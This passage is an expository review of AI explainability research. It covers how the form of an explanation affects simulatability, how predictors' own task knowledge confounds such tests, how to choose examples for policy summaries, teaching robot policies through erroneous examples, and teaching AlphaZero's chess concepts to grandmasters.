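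The form of the explanation matters too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several forms using 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages of text. A language model read an explanation of another model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the improvement in the share of predictions that matched exactly, in percentage points:

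| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten in fluent English | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

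Picking out influential words didn't help predict behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem might lead us to expect this, but here it was probably because single words carry too little information. Making the attributions more readable didn't help much either.

The large benefit from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In one successful example, the second question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't discuss that office, which nearly gave away the answer. Hong and Roth also used each model's reasoning to predict the other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2, so most of what the predictor learned was evidently about the passage and the questions.

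### Predictors that do the task themselves

Someone who knows nothing about the robot's policy can still guess that the robot will charge when its battery is at 1, because she knows what batteries are for. Language models have likewise learned a lot about the tasks in these experiments, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that this knowledge accounts for most of their success at predicting behaviour.

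The researchers asked language models to predict the answers of classifiers that sorted texts by topic, emotion or the profession of the person described. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, predictors that had seen only the names of the categories scored over 70 per cent, which means they made at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes too. Balancing right and wrong answers is therefore only a partial safeguard, because a text that misleads one model is likely to mislead another.

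Adding explanations usually raised these scores only slightly, and quite different explanations could have the same effect. For a classifier choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against being a dentist. Predictors scored 71.2 per cent with either. Reminding them that they were imitating a classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the task was difficult, such as telling anger from annoyance, presumably because the predictors knew less about the task themselves.

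One possible remedy is to hide the names of the categories, so that the predictor has to answer with a label such as "Class 0", but an explanation can then improve predictions just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that consists only of the hidden name, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It beat every real method of explanation they tested. Similarly, if an experimenter called the robot's two actions A and B, the explanation "A means charging" would greatly improve people's predictions without telling them anything about how the robot decides.

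The improvements were small but statistically significant, so these results don't prove that predictors ignore explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mostly on inputs that the model gets wrong, comparing every method with one that only leaks the label, and using several different predictors. Mayne and colleagues' measure partly avoids the problem, since it subtracts what the predictor could do without the explanation. But the success of their borrowed explanations suggests that the remaining improvement can also come from knowledge of the task.

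### Choosing examples that teach a policy

A policy's owner may learn more by watching it than by reading about it, but can't watch it in every situation. A policy summary is a small set of examples chosen to show how the policy behaves. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) distinguishes two ways of choosing them. One is to pick the states that matter most, such as those with the largest gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions. The other is to assume a particular learner and pick the examples from which that learner could best work out the rest of the policy.

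For the robot, the first way would show the owner both the decision to turn back and the quirk in a summary of just two states from the trip that starts at b = 7 and d = 1. VIPER's tree did not show both. With the rewards from the VIPER example, the biggest gap on that trip is at b = 3 and d = 3, where another job would strand the robot. The second biggest is at b = 9 and d = 0, where working would lead to three more jobs and charging leads to none.

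In the second way, success means that the learner can reproduce the agent's policy from the summary. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that this works worse when the summary was designed for a different kind of learner. The simulated learners either imitated what they saw or used inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward the agent seems to be maximising and then predicting which actions would maximise it.

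Even two simple learners can need different examples. Suppose the summary shows the robot charging at b = 4 and d = 5, and working at b = 5 and d = 4. A learner who copies the nearest example, and charges if there is a tie, will match the robot in 99 states. A learner who looks only at the battery will conclude that the robot charges when b ≤ 4. This rule fits both examples but matches the robot in only 74 states. A third example, in which the robot works at b = 3 and d = 1, would show the second learner that distance matters. But it would also lead the first learner to work in ten states where the robot charges, reducing her matches to 89.

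Lage and colleagues found that people reconstruct an agent's policy in different ways in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit the method they are using can improve their performance. How good a summary is therefore depends on who reads it. Learners who try to infer an agent's goals assume that it acts sensibly, so they will tend to miss pointless behaviour, such as charging a full battery, unless one of the examples shows it.

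### Learning a robot's policy from its mistakes

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils correct a wrong answer and explain the mistake. The study used the policies of two simulated robots, including a taxi that delivered packages on a small grid. Each demonstration let people rule out some of the robot's possible priorities. If the taxi goes two steps out of its way to avoid one square of mud, its penalty for crossing mud must be at least as large as its penalty for taking two steps.

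The study disguised the mud as yellow squares so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. This hides the task better than renaming a classifier's categories does, because nothing else in the game reveals what the squares stand for.

After the demonstrations, one group practised by predicting the robot's path on new grids, and another did the same but also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, based on mistakes that earlier learners had made, and had to explain the error and correct it. Of the 39 participants, 30 took a second test about a day later. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests, while the group that only predicted got slightly worse. Narayan thinks this suggests that the techniques help people remember a policy. But the results supported none of the study's six hypotheses, and differences of this size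 could easily arise by chance among so few people.

Of the 25 participants who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot gained or lost, and they generally predicted its paths better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated its goal. Narayan notes that this kind of reasoning might help people learn policies, or might just come naturally to people who are good at learning them. The people who predicted best seem to have had a general idea of what the robot was trading off, rather than a collection of remembered paths.

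### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach people concepts learned by AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. The researchers developed a method for extracting concepts that human players might not already have. They gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions.

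Nobody, including the grandmasters, could reproduce AlphaZero's play from a handful of concepts. If the grandmasters still understood something about why it plays certain moves, they are a better counterexample to the reproduction requirement than the engineer who hasn't heard about her robot's quirk, because she can predict 99 per cent of the robot's actions, while they can predict AlphaZero's moves only in some kinds of position. A defender of the requirement could reply that the grandmasters understood AlphaZero exactly to the extent that they could now predict its moves.

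It's also possible that the grandmasters learned about chess and not about AlphaZero. A player who gets better at finding strong moves will agree more often with a program that usually plays them, just as Poché and colleagues' predictors agreed with classifiers by doing the same task. Testing grandmasters on positions where AlphaZero goes wrong could separate the two possibilities. Someone who has only improved at chess would expect it to play the correct move, while someone who understands how it evaluates positions might predict the mistake. Schut and colleagues want to use AI systems to extend human knowledge, so learning about chess would be enough for their purpose.

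How much the concepts helped also depended on who was learning them. A grandmaster can take a new idea and calculate what it implies in an unfamiliar position. The same idea would be just as true for a beginner, but would probably not help them choose better moves.

### True explanations that don't improve predictions

The same thing happens with explanations of neural networks. Colin and colleagues note that a complete list of a classifier's weights would be completely faithful and contain everything needed to predict its answers, but nobody could use it. A reader could do the arithmetic for the robot's two-unit network in her head. With a computer, she could predict every output of a larger network, but only by running a copy, which the reproduction requirement rules out. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on its reader's skill, tools and patience.

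An explanation can also score zero because the reader could already make the test's predictions without it. Someone who knows that Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113 can improve her score little by learning about the circles and cosines it uses. If she already predicts every output correctly, the normalised gain is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The experimenter would have to ask about something else, such as the effect of deleting a frequency.

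Rare behaviour raises a similar difficulty. A test on 16 of the robot's 100 states, chosen at random, has an 84 per cent chance of missing the quirk. Even if the test covered all 100, telling the owner about the quirk would improve her accuracy by only one percentage point, whereas replacing "charge when b ≤ 4" with "charge when b ≤ d" would improve it by 25. Yet if she wants to know why her robot hasn't moved since Tuesday, she needs the explanation of the quirk. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.
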